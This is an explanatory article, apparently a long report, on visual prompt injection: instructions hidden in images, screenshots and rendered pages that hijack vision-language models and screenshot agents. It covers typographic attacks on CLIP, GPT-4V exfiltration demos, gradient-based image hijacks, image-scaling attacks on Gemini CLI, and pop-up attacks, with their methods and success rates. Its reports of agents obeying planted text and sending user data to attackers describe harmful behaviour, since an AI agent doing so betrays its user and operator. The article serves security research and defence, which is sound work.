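# Hidden instructions in screenshots and in text rendered as images

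## How a model reads an image, and why a text filter does not

Visual prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in an image so that a model reading the image follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. It targets vision-language models, which take images and text together and produce text or tool calls (structured requests to run a program, send a message or click a button). Agents now use these models to operate computers through screenshots, process photographed receipts and browse the web. Some developers also render long passages of ordinary text as images to use fewer tokens, a technique called optical context compression. In all these settings, words reach the model as pixels, so a security check that inspects only character strings does not detect them, and a person may not notice them either.

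### Instructions and data in one sequence

Visual prompt injection is a type of prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that an AI system reads to make it act against its user's or operator's wishes. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of recruiting software that uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. The software pastes each CV below the scoring instructions, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. If the model does so, it has treated data as an instruction.

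SQL injection, a problem in older software, looks similar. An attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. Language models have no such separation. A model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence of tokens. That sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, along with the user's request and the CV.

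Developers can mark which parts of the input are instructions and which are data, and they can train a model to give priority to the operator and the user. Both measures make prompt injection harder. David C describes them as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one, and he doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

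The damage from an injection depends on what the model can do. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term agent hijacking for injections that redirect an agent with tools. CAISI staff frequently got an agent to download and run an untrusted program, to send a user's cloud files to a stranger, and to email personalised phishing messages to everyone the user was due to meet.

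One obvious defence is a filter that searches incoming text for suspicious phrases. David C warns against relying on this, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. With an image, the filter often has no text to search at all, because of how the model processes the image.

### From pixels to image tokens

A screenshot may be shrunk before the model reads it. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide to image input for its Claude models, an image uses one token for every block of 28 by 28 pixels, with the number of blocks rounded up in each direction. A screenshot 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high therefore needs 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens at full size. Claude models from version 4.7 onward accept up to 4,784 image tokens, so they take it as it is. Earlier models accept at most 1,568, so it has to be shrunk to fit.

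For those earlier models, the software shrinks the image to the largest size that keeps its proportions and fits the limit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains the procedure with this same example. The result is 1456 by 819 pixels, or 52 × 30 = 1,560 image tokens. Because 819 does not divide evenly by 28, the software adds 21 blank rows at the bottom. Shrinking the image removes about two fifths of its pixels and reduces a letter's height from twelve pixels to nine.

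OpenAI uses blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. Its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, takes the same screenshot without shrinking it, as 60 × 34 = 2,040 blocks, and the company multiplies that count by 1.2 for billing. Image processing varies by company and model, so two models can receive different pictures from the same file.

Neither company's guide describes the network behind these blocks, but open models show the usual design. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) gives the steps in order. The software cuts a large image into tiles of, say, 448 by 448 pixels, and each tile into small square patches. An image encoder, which is itself a neural network, turns every patch into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Patches in the same tile can exchange information at this stage, while patches in different tiles cannot. A small projection network then converts the vectors to the length that the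 language model works with. To save computation, the system also merges neighbouring patches, typically in squares of two by two. For a tile of height H and width W, patches P pixels wide and merging in squares of D by D, the number of image tokens is

N = HW / (D²P²)

With 448-pixel tiles, 14-pixel patches and two-by-two merging, each tile becomes 256 image tokens, which is the count *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives for InternVL3.5-14B. The older LLaVA-1.5-13B shrinks everything to 336 by 336 pixels and does no merging, so it produces 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. In both models, an image token corresponds to a small square of the picture rather than to a letter or a word. That square might hold three letters of small type, a corner of one large letter or a piece of sky.

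Processing text takes fewer steps. A tokenizer splits it into entries from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up one vector for each entry. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes how N image vectors and K text vectors, all of the same length, form a single sequence of N + K vectors for the language model to process. Words in the picture are therefore part of the same sequence as the user's words. In LLaVA, the system prompt comes first, then the image, then the user's request, according to *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025).

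Every text token has a number in the vocabulary, which a program can turn back into characters for a filter to check. Image tokens have no such number, and the system does not otherwise convert the words in a picture into a character string between receiving the file and giving the model's answer. Some filters therefore add a separate step, optical character recognition (OCR), which converts text in an image into characters. One can also ask the model to transcribe the picture, but the model has already read the picture by the time the string appears in its output.

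In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) studied how four open models read text in an image without first transcribing it. They laid random English words over photographs and asked the models for the word. They then looked for the attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the sequence to another) whose output contributed most to the right answer. When they replaced the output of the top tenth of heads with an average value, the models could no longer transcribe the words. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads from the late layers did less harm. The top heads also do more than read text. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing instead of a word, the model answered "feathers".

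The same team combined the weights of these heads into one matrix that translates an image token into the nearest words in the vocabulary. It worked on image tokens that the language model's first layer had not yet processed. A patch showing the word "PATHWAY" was translated as "pathway". The image encoder's output therefore already contains the word, in a form that a researcher with access to the model's weights can decode but a filter in front of a commercial service cannot.

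Where in the network a model uses the text in an image depends on the model's design. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, compared models' internal activity on photographs containing writing and on copies with the writing painted out. They then erased the main directions of that difference while the models ran. In Qwen3-VL-4B, which feeds image features into several layers, the largest drop in text-reading accuracy was 69.6 percentage points, halfway through the network. In InternVL3.5-4B, where all image tokens go in at the start, the largest drop was 75.3 points, at layer 2.

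Switching off a model's ability to read text in images might be a defence, but an agent has to read buttons, menus and forms to do its job, and these use the same pathway as an attacker's sentence. A smaller problem is that the erasure can harm other abilities, depending on the model. It did surprisingly little harm to Qwen3-VL-4B, whose score at counting objects rose from 91.4% to 95.7% with one version of the erasure, while its spatial reasoning score fell by two points. InternVL3.5-4B fell from 69.2% to 25% on the same spatial test.

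### One request, three recipients

A developer who wants a model to answer a question about a picture sends a request with two parts. Simplified from the format in Anthropic's guide, it looks like this:

```json
"content": [
  { "type": "image",
    "source": { "type": "base64",
                "media_type": "image/png",
                "data": "iVBORw0KGgo..." } },
  { "type": "text",
    "text": "What is the total on this invoice?" }
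]
```

The long value after "data" is the compressed image file encoded as text (base64), so searching it for a word printed on the invoice finds nothing. A developer can also send a web address or a file number instead, which leaves even less in the request for a filter to examine.

| Part of the request | Text-only filter | User | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | The full string | The full string | Text tokens |
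| The picture | No words from the picture | The picture at its original size, if the user opens it | Image tokens, sometimes from a smaller copy |
| File name and metadata | Possibly, if the developer passes them on | Possibly | Nothing |

Anthropic states that Claude receives no metadata from images, and OpenAI states that its models do not process file names or metadata. An attacker therefore gains nothing by putting instructions in the metadata, but a developer cannot use it to pass the model a warning either.

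The table contains two mismatches, and a third appears once the material is a web page.

The user and the model can see different content in what is nominally the same image. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes images that looked harmless at full size and revealed instructions only after a system had shrunk them. Trail of Bits used them to extract user data from several products, including Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant. A mismatch can also arise without this technique, because an agent may take many screenshots during a task that nobody looks at.

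A text-only filter receives strings, so it can't read words that reach the model as pixels. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues at the network company Cisco point out that instructions in images may therefore bypass safety layers that handle only text. They gave four models 1,000 harmful requests, once as plain text and once as an image of the text. GPT-4o gave usable help with 35.6% of the text versions and 7.7% of the images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 46.6% and 16.4%. For Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B, the images worked nearly as well as the text, provided the writing was legible. So on some models a harmful request is less likely to succeed as an image, but an image may still be worth using to get past the filter.

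A web page or an email exists both as source text and as what a browser displays, and the two can contain different words. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes an email with instructions in white text. The user sees blank space, while an agent processing the email reads a command to forward confidential mail. Conversely, a banner can display a sentence that the source contains only as an image file. An agent that reads the source and an agent that reads a screenshot may therefore receive different text from the same page.

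These mismatches do not always occur together, so it helps to name them separately. A filter that scans the email's source receives the white text that the user cannot see. The user can read the words in the banner, but the filter cannot. Neither can read the hidden text in the Trail of Bits images.

### What the attacker controls

Any claim that an attack works depends on what the attacker was allowed to do. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) provides a sensible baseline. The attacker controls an image that the agent will read, such as a document, a posted picture or part of a web page. The attacker may also send images to the model and study its responses, but cannot access the model's weights, the user's request, the system prompt, the tool definitions or the chat history.

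The user has asked for something specific, such as the value of one field in a form, and the instructions in the image have to compete with that request. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the agent carries out a different task chosen by the attacker, not when its answer merely gets worse. They concentrate on harmful tasks, such as disclosing private information or issuing a tool call with values the attacker supplied.

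By this standard, the Cisco experiment tested something closer to a malicious user than a malicious document, because its images contained the harmful request itself and there was no legitimate task to override. Its percentages show how differently models treat text and pictures, but they don't measure the risk of an agent being hijacked.

### Attack success rate, and the number of tries

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. "Attempts" and "test cases" can give wildly different numbers for the same system. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

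1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance per try. For one try that is 1%, and for 100 tries it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even an attack that works once in a thousand tries has a chance of nearly 10% over 100 of them.

Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, against an attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. If 1% is the share of single attempts that succeed, the calculation above applies, and an attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed. If it is the share of environments in which at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds, each attempt has only about a 0.01% chance of success. In its note to the figure, Anthropic refers to a percentage of attacks encountered, which fits the first reading better.

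Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. When CAISI repeated five text-based attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With a starting rate of 57%, the formula would predict practically 100%. Some attacks succeeded much more often than others, which is not visible in the average, and repetition does little for an attack that almost never works.

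Attackers can also revise an attack in response to how the target model answers. The formula underestimates the success of these adaptive attacks, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. Making many attempts has a similar effect. In a later public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

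## Instructions in pictures before screenshot agents, 2019 to 2023

Before agents began to operate computers through screenshots, researchers had found three methods for making a picture affect a model in ways its viewer would not expect. An attacker can write words in the picture, calculate small pixel changes that push a particular model towards a chosen output, or prepare a large picture that turns into a different one when software shrinks it. Writing words requires almost no knowledge, calculating pixel changes normally requires the model's weights, and a shrinking attack requires the details of the resizing software, which an attacker can usually work out by testing. These differences largely explain why written words and resizing became practical attacks on commercial products, while calculated changes mostly stayed in research papers.

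### Labels that change what CLIP reports

In early 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. OpenAI trained its image half and text half together on pictures and captions from the internet, so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. To classify a photograph, a user writes some candidate labels and picks the one whose vector is closest to the photograph's. A user can also train a small classifier on the output of the image half. Both methods produce a score for each label; CLIP does not chat or carry out requests.

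CLIP did, however, learn to use text in images to classify them. Alec Radford, who developed it, noticed this and suggested testing whether an attacker could exploit it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports those tests and identifies a likely cause. Many neurons near the end of CLIP's image encoder respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. The network's summary of a picture therefore loses much of the difference between an object and its written name.

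The researchers called the resulting weakness a typographic attack. Their first attempts used handwritten labels on ordinary objects. In one example described by The Decoder, CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod because a note attached to it read "iPod". OpenAI pointed out that such an attack needs only pen and paper. Earlier attacks on image classifiers used stickers with specially computed patterns.

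To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues pasted a short word eight times onto photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, always in the same positions and a consistent font. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's class became the most likely one, and excluded photographs that CLIP had already put in that class. Writing "pizza" across one photograph of a chihuahua changed the classifier's best guess from "Chihuahua", at 17.5%, to "pizza", at 83.7%.

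Across more than 1,000 photographs, adding the word "trash" made the model classify 95.4% as waste containers, while "shark" made it classify 62.2% as great white sharks and "meow" made it classify 46.5% as Siamese cats. The best attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed only about 7% of the pixels. The researchers hand-picked the words by looking for neurons that reacted strongly to text and by trying short class names, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse.

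People have a milder version of the same problem, called the Stroop effect. They are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of ink when it spells the name of a different colour. CLIP cannot take more time over a difficult case, and it made very many errors on the same test.

A typographic attack changes what a model reports seeing but does not give it an order. Written instructions can only work on a system that acts on sentences. Developers soon built such systems, often by connecting CLIP's image encoder to a language model. One was LLaVA, an open model from 2023. Being able to read labels did not automatically make these models obey written instructions. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) found in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* that simply adding a written prompt to an image did not work on LLaVA or on PandaGPT, another open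 model of the time.

### GPT-4V follows text in uploaded images

A few months later it did work on a stronger model, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Users began publishing attacks on GPT-4V soon after OpenAI made it available in ChatGPT. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collected several of them.

The simplest example came from Meet Patel. He uploaded a white image with clearly visible black text and asked the model to describe it. The text contained an instruction to greet the user instead, and the model followed it over the user's request, though the result was harmless.

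Johann Rehberger demonstrated that instructions in an image could make GPT-4V leak a private conversation. He uploaded a cartoon of a robot, with instructions in its speech bubbles, to a chat that already contained the conversation. GPT-4V summarised the conversation, put the summary into a web address on a server that Rehberger controlled, and presented that address as the location of an image. When the chat page tried to load the image, it sent the address, including the summary, to the server. Rehberger showed the entry in the server's log.

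This attack worked because the model followed instructions in the picture and the chat page loaded images from a third-party server. OpenAI could have fixed the second weakness without making the model better at resisting instructions. Rehberger had reported the image-loading weakness in April, six months earlier, and Willison was surprised that it still worked.

Riley Goodside hid text in an image that looked like a blank white square by writing it in a shade of white very slightly different from the background. When he asked what the image said, GPT-4V claimed not to know and then advertised a sale at a cosmetics shop, following the hidden instructions. The two shades look the same to a person, but the image file stores them as different numbers, which the model processes. Daniel Feldman did something similar with an image of a CV. His example resembles David C's example of recruiting software,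 except that the instruction is in an image.

These demonstrations prove that GPT-4V could follow instructions in an image in October 2023, but none came with a success rate. Willison blamed the gullibility of language models, which follow malicious instructions as well as helpful ones. That seems right, and the failure on LLaVA and PandaGPT suggests that a model must also be fairly good at reading and following instructions before a written instruction can hijack it. If so, progress in these abilities made models more vulnerable, at least at first.

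Writing instructions in the picture became the main method of visual prompt injection, and attackers later used faint text against AI browsers. Conventional written instructions have since become less effective. When Chen and colleagues tested them in 2026 on commercial models with a realistic user request, they succeeded at most 18% of the time. The team's own method, which adapts the wording to the model's answers, succeeded at least 47% of the time.

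### Calculated changes to the pixels

An attacker can change the class that an image classifier assigns to a photograph by adding a small, calculated pattern that contains no text and that a person may not notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. A classifier limits the attacker to a fixed set of classes, but a vision-language model produces text, so in principle the attacker can try to make it output any sentence.

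Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried hiding instructions in pictures in July 2023. In their scenario, the victim is an ordinary user who receives a picture by email or finds it on a website, then asks a chatbot about it. The attacker prepares the picture in advance and never sees the conversation.

The calculation starts from a target output, which is the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. It also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model currently is from producing that text. The researchers used cross-entropy, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each successive token of the target. They then searched for a change δ to the original picture x that makes the loss as small as possible:

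minimise over δ: L( M(q, x + δ), y )

Here M is the model, q is the user's question, y is the target output and L is the loss. The attacker does not know what the user will ask, so the search uses a set of plausible questions. In each round, a program runs the model on the current picture and computes the loss. It then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value would reduce the loss, adjusts the values accordingly and repeats.

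The attacker needs the model's weights for that middle step. A colour picture 224 pixels square consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. With the weights, a program can trace the loss backwards through the network and, in a single pass, find which way to change each number. This list of directions is called the gradient. A commercial service returns only an answer, so an attacker without the weights would have to change the picture, ask again and compare the answers. A tiny change usually leaves the answer exactly as it was.

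Bagdasaryan and colleagues thought it realistic to assume access to the model's weights, since companies were publishing the weights of some strong models and those of others might leak. They first tried to make the picture's vectors equal to those of a written instruction. This failed because the image encoder and the text vocabulary come from different models, whose vectors lie too far apart. They then altered the picture to make the model produce the output they wanted.

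With this method they made PandaGPT reply with a phishing message when asked about a picture. They also made LLaVA talk like a pirate for the rest of a conversation, while it still discussed the picture. They did this by making the model's first reply contain an instruction to itself. The reply stayed in the conversation history, and the model followed the instruction in later replies. The user could see the instruction in the first reply, so the attack was hardly stealthy. The researchers also did not limit how much the picture could change. They presented a handful of examples as proofs of concept and did not report success rates.

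In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) kept every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, within a fixed distance of its value in the original picture. They minimised the loss over a set of 52,000 instructions that a user might give, so that one picture would work for almost any request. They then tested the pictures on requests they had not used in the calculation and reported the success rates. Their model was a version of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters.

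Their targets included an exact sentence directing the user to a malicious download, a correctly formatted email command that sends the user's text to the attacker, and an answer to a harmful request. In the last case, the user is the attacker and no hijacking takes place.

| Largest change to any colour value | Exact sentence | Email command with the user's text | Answer to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
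| 32 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| No change | 0% | 0% | 4% |

A barely perceptible change of 4 out of 255 was enough for all three, while a change of 2 was nearly useless. The researchers also ran a leading attack on text, which searches for a string of nonsense tokens. It succeeded 13.5% of the time on the exact sentence and never on the email command. Text is harder to attack because tokens can't be changed by small amounts the way colour values can.

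The attacks worked less well when the attacker controlled only part of the picture, which is the more relevant case for screenshots. Someone who places an advertisement on a web page controls one rectangle and may not know where on the screen it will appear. With a square patch in a fixed position, covering 7% of the picture, the model produced the exact sentence 95% of the time but the email command only 4% of the time. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover 51% of the picture to reach 98% on the exact sentence, and at that size it never produced a working email command. Even an attacker with access to the model's weights would therefore have struggled to steal data through a banner advertisement.

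Some behaviours are hard to specify as a single target sentence. Bailey and colleagues wanted LLaVA to act as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, whatever the question. They gave the model a written prompt saying so, recorded the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token, and searched for a picture that produced the same probabilities without the prompt. Given the picture and asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber. The success rate was 85% with no limit on the change to the picture, 40% with a limit of 32, and 5% with a limit of 8, so a behaviour this subtle apparently requires a fairly noticeable change.

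The greatest weakness was transfer, meaning whether a picture calculated for one model works on another. Pictures made for LLaVA had a 0% success rate on BLIP-2, another open model, and vice versa. Bailey and colleagues then calculated one picture for two models at once, which succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP but still never on BLIP-2. They saw a hint of progress in the loss on BLIP-2, which fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4, and suggested that a larger collection of models might close the gap.

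That has not happened so far. The gradient-based pictures that Chen and colleagues tried in 2026 had a 0% success rate on every model they tested. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), which studies attacks on agents that act on what they see, still includes a threat model in which the attacker has the weights, the gradients and the system prompt. So for closed commercial models, gradient-based pictures are a smaller worry than written words. An organisation that runs a published model unchanged is more exposed, because an attacker can download the same weights and prepare the picture at leisure.

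### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Image-scaling attacks exploit the resizing of a picture before the model runs. Many image classifiers of the 2010s accepted only one size of picture, typically 224 by 224 pixels, so the surrounding software shrank everything to fit. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the attack with a picture that showed a sheep at full size but a wolf after Caffe, a popular machine-learning framework, had resized it. The classifier correctly reported a white wolf, because it received the resized picture rather than the one on the user's screen.

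A small grid shows how this is possible. Suppose software has to shrink a picture from 9 by 9 pixels to 3 by 3. One method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps only one pixel from each block of nine, in this example the middle one. Another method replaces each block with its average. In the grid below, a dot is a white pixel (value 255) and # is a black pixel (value 0).

```text
Large picture         One pixel      Average of
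(9 × 9)               per block      each block

. . . . . . . . .     # . .          227  255  255
. # . . . . . . .     # . .          227  255  255
. . . . . . . . .     # # #          227  227  227
. . . . . . . . .
. # . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
. # . . # . . # .
. . . . . . . . .
```

The large picture is white with five scattered dots. Nearest-neighbour scaling turns it into a bold letter L, while averaging produces an almost invisible L because it mixes each dot with eight white pixels, which gives (8 × 255 + 0) / 9 ≈ 227. To get a black L from averaging, the attacker would have to blacken all nine pixels in five of the blocks, which would make the L visible in the large picture too.

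Five dots would stand out on a white background, but they are easier to hide in the texture of a photograph. Shrinking the picture more also helps the attacker, who can leave unchanged any pixels the software doesn't use. Nearest-neighbour scaling uses one pixel in nine at a ratio of three, and one in 64 at a ratio of eight.

Most software uses a method somewhere between these two. A scaling method computes each new pixel as a weighted average over a small window of the old picture, then moves the window by a step equal to the old width divided by the new width. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) traced the weakness to the relative lengths of the window and the step. If the step is longer, the software skips pixels.

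Their example uses bilinear scaling, a common default whose window is two pixels wide, to shrink a row of nine pixels to two. The step is 9 / 2 = 4.5. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old pixels, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six pixels have no effect, so an attacker can control the result by changing only the third, fourth and seventh.

The same arithmetic suggests that large uploads give an attacker far more room to hide instructions than ordinary screenshots do. Shrinking a screenshot from 1920 to 1456 pixels in width, as in the earlier example from Anthropic's guide, means a step of about 1.3, so plain bilinear scaling would skip no pixels. For a photograph 6,000 pixels wide shrunk to the same width, the step would be 4.1, and about three quarters of the pixels would have no effect on the result.

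Finding the right pixel values is an optimisation problem, and it resembles the one in the previous section:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

S is the picture that people should see, T is the small picture that the model should receive, and Δ is the change to S. The attacker wants the smallest change for which every pixel of the shrunken picture is within ε of T. The formula contains no neural network. "Scale", the resizing step, is a short, published procedure that multiplies the picture by fixed numbers. So the attacker does not need the model's weights, and the same picture works on any model that uses the same resizing software.

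The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size. Xiao and colleagues found that trial and error was enough to work these out, because developers mostly use a few open-source libraries. Their attacks succeeded against the image-recognition services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent without knowledge of the services' inner workings. Baidu's service identified one of their sheep images as a grey wolf with a score of 0.94. Nearly all the default scaling methods in the three frameworks they examined were vulnerable.

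For several years this remained a research problem. In a press release from TU Braunschweig (2020), Konrad Rieck, one of Quiring's co-authors, said that nobody had yet reported a real attack. His team had developed a defence that cleans exactly the pixels the scaling method relies on, and reported that it stopped attackers who knew about it. A later conference paper, *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined the weakness in scaling with weaknesses in the classifier behind it and found that most existing defences then failed. Detection looked more promising. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) reliably detected attacks that replaced the whole shrunken picture, even when the attacker adapted to the detector, and did well on attacks that changed only a small part.

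### The return of image scaling in 2025

A successful scaling attack on a classifier produces a wrong label. If the target is a vision-language model, the hidden picture can contain a sentence, which can lead an agent to take an action. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that AI products were also vulnerable to scaling attacks. Many of them shrink large uploads before passing them to the model, which can then read any text that appears in the smaller image.

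The company described its attack on the Gemini CLI assistant in the most detail. The researchers had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that links web applications, and kept the default settings, which let the assistant use Zapier's tools without asking the user. The user then uploaded a picture that looked harmless. The shrunken copy contained instructions, which the assistant followed by emailing data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The user never saw the shrunken copy or received a request for confirmation.

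Trail of Bits also reported successful attacks on Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models, was especially misleading because it shows the user the original full-size image rather than the copy the model receives, so even someone who checked the screen carefully would have been falsely reassured.

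The attack required some preparation for each product, because scaling methods with the same name behave differently from one software library to another. The researchers sent test patterns to each system to find out which version it used, as Xiao and colleagues had done with cloud services six years earlier. Trail of Bits gave no success rates, and its results are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a random user, but they show that several widely used products had the weakness. At the Black Hat Europe conference that year, Trail of Bits extended the argument to other kinds of processing done before a model receives its input, including changes to audio.

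The company's first recommendation is to limit the size of uploads and not shrink pictures at all. It advises against just looking for the safest scaling method, because other attacks are possible besides the known ones. If a product has to alter a picture, it should show the user the version that the model will receive, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces, where previews are rare.

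A preview would have exposed the instructions in the Gemini CLI attack if the user had looked at it. It would not help against Goodside's off-white text, which is just as hard to see in the copy the model receives, or against calculated changes of a few units per colour value. Trail of Bits therefore puts more emphasis on requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. This rule would have stopped the calendar data from being sent without the user's approval, however the instructions had got into the picture. It also makes an agent less convenient, since part of an agent's appeal is that the user doesn't have to approve every step.

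## Agents and browsers that work from screenshots, from 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic released a tool that lets its Claude models operate a computer through screenshots. As Willison reported, the company warned developers that instructions on web pages or in images might override the user's. Anthropic's guide to the 2026 version, *Computer use tool*, still has this warning in almost the same words.

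The 2023 attacks on GPT-4V depended on a user uploading the attacker's picture. A screenshot agent takes its own pictures of whatever is on the screen. It also controls a mouse and keyboard, so an instruction in a picture can lead it to delete a file or send an email instead of just giving a strange answer.

### The screenshot loop

Suppose a user asks the agent to save a picture of a cat to the desktop, which is the example in Anthropic's guide. The work proceeds in a loop:

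1. A program written by the developer sends the request to the model, along with a list of actions that the model may ask for, such as taking a screenshot, clicking or typing.
2. The model answers with a structured request, for instance to click at a certain position.
3. The program parses the answer and carries out the action on the computer.
4. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model.
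5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model answers without asking for an action.

OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same loop for GPT models. In *AgentHijack* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues write it as three functions:

```text
y(t)   = M( I(t), b, h(t) )
a(t)   = P( y(t) )
E(t+1) = T( E(t), a(t) )
```

At each step, the model receives a screenshot, the user's task and the history, and produces an output. A parser turns that output into an action. Carrying out the action changes the state of the computer, and the next screenshot shows the result.

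An attacker normally cannot change the user's task, the model or the parser. But strangers supply much of what appears in the screenshot I, from advertisements and product photos to incoming messages. Their words become image tokens in the same sequence as the user's request, so anyone who can place content on the screen can write to the agent's context. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *VPI-Bench* that this does not require breaking into a website. Sellers can edit their own shop pages, and anyone can send an email.

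OpenAI tells developers to treat everything on the screen as untrusted and to count only direct instructions from the user as permission, but the loop does not enforce this rule. Anthropic runs classifiers on the screenshots. When they flag a possible injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user.

Two features of newer agents affect security. A model can request several actions in one reply, such as a click followed by typing, before it receives another screenshot. A single reply can therefore complete a multi-step operation, so Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to check each action separately. Claude can also zoom in on part of the screen at full resolution, which makes small labels legible and presumably does the same for small text planted by an attacker.

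### What the source contains and what the screen shows

When a browser turns a page's source into pixels, some text disappears or changes. The table below compares an agent that reads the raw source, an agent that reads screenshots, and a person looking at the page. It covers only content in the part of the page currently on screen.

| Content | Agent reading source | Agent reading pixels | Person |
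|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Yes | No | No |
| Text of zero size | Yes | No | No |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Yes, unless software removes them | No | No |
| White text on an identical white background | Yes | No | No |
| Faint text | Yes, unless it is part of a picture | Often | Rarely |
| Text inside a picture | No, apart from any written description of the picture | Yes, if legible | Yes, if legible |
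| Text in a misleading font | The underlying characters | The shapes on the screen | The shapes on the screen |

HTML comments are programmers' notes that a browser does not display. Invisible Unicode characters have a number in the international standard for text but no visible shape. A page can supply its own font, and a font can draw any shape for any character, so a misleading font can make the screen display a different sentence from the one in the source. Goodside's off-white text from 2023 belongs in the row for faint text.

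Developers who switch from source to screenshots close the first four hiding places, but faint text and anything in plain view can still reach the agent. They also lose the obvious place for a filter, because most defences for web agents read the page's text, which a screenshot-only agent never receives, as Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *SnapGuard*. Misleading fonts can get instructions past even a filter that reads the source, because it may approve a harmless sentence there while the font shows the agent a different one.

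Many agents use both kinds of input. OpenAI's guide describes a setup in which the model writes short scripts to inspect the page and also takes screenshots. Another common design, called Set-of-Mark, puts a numbered tag on every clickable element in the screenshot. Developers often combine it with the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that screen readers for blind users also rely on. Such an agent can pick up an instruction from the screenshot, the tree or both.

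### Pop-ups that a person would close

A screenshot agent receives roughly what a person would see, so a person watching the screen would have a good chance of noticing an attack. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) argued in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* that an attack does not need to be hidden if the agent is unsupervised. They tested pop-ups that an experienced user would find suspicious and ignore.

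Each pop-up contained a short summary of the user's request to make it look relevant, a command to click on it, and a banner resembling a button. For agents that also read the accessibility tree, the researchers added a matching text description. They inserted the pop-ups into 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a test environment for desktop work, and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, a similar one for websites. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

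On average, the agents clicked on the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. They almost never clicked on blank pop-ups, so the text was responsible. The researchers discarded the clicks and let the agents continue, so the 86% measures how easily the agents were distracted and gives little evidence about harm. Even without pop-ups, the screenshot agents completed only 6% to 22% of the desktop tasks.

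The default attack assumed that the attacker knew the user's request, which an advertiser normally would not. Zhang and colleagues also tried two versions that did not require this knowledge, one using a fake virus warning and the other a guess at the request based on what was on the screen. The desktop results below are for GPT-4 Turbo and the web results are for GPT-4o.

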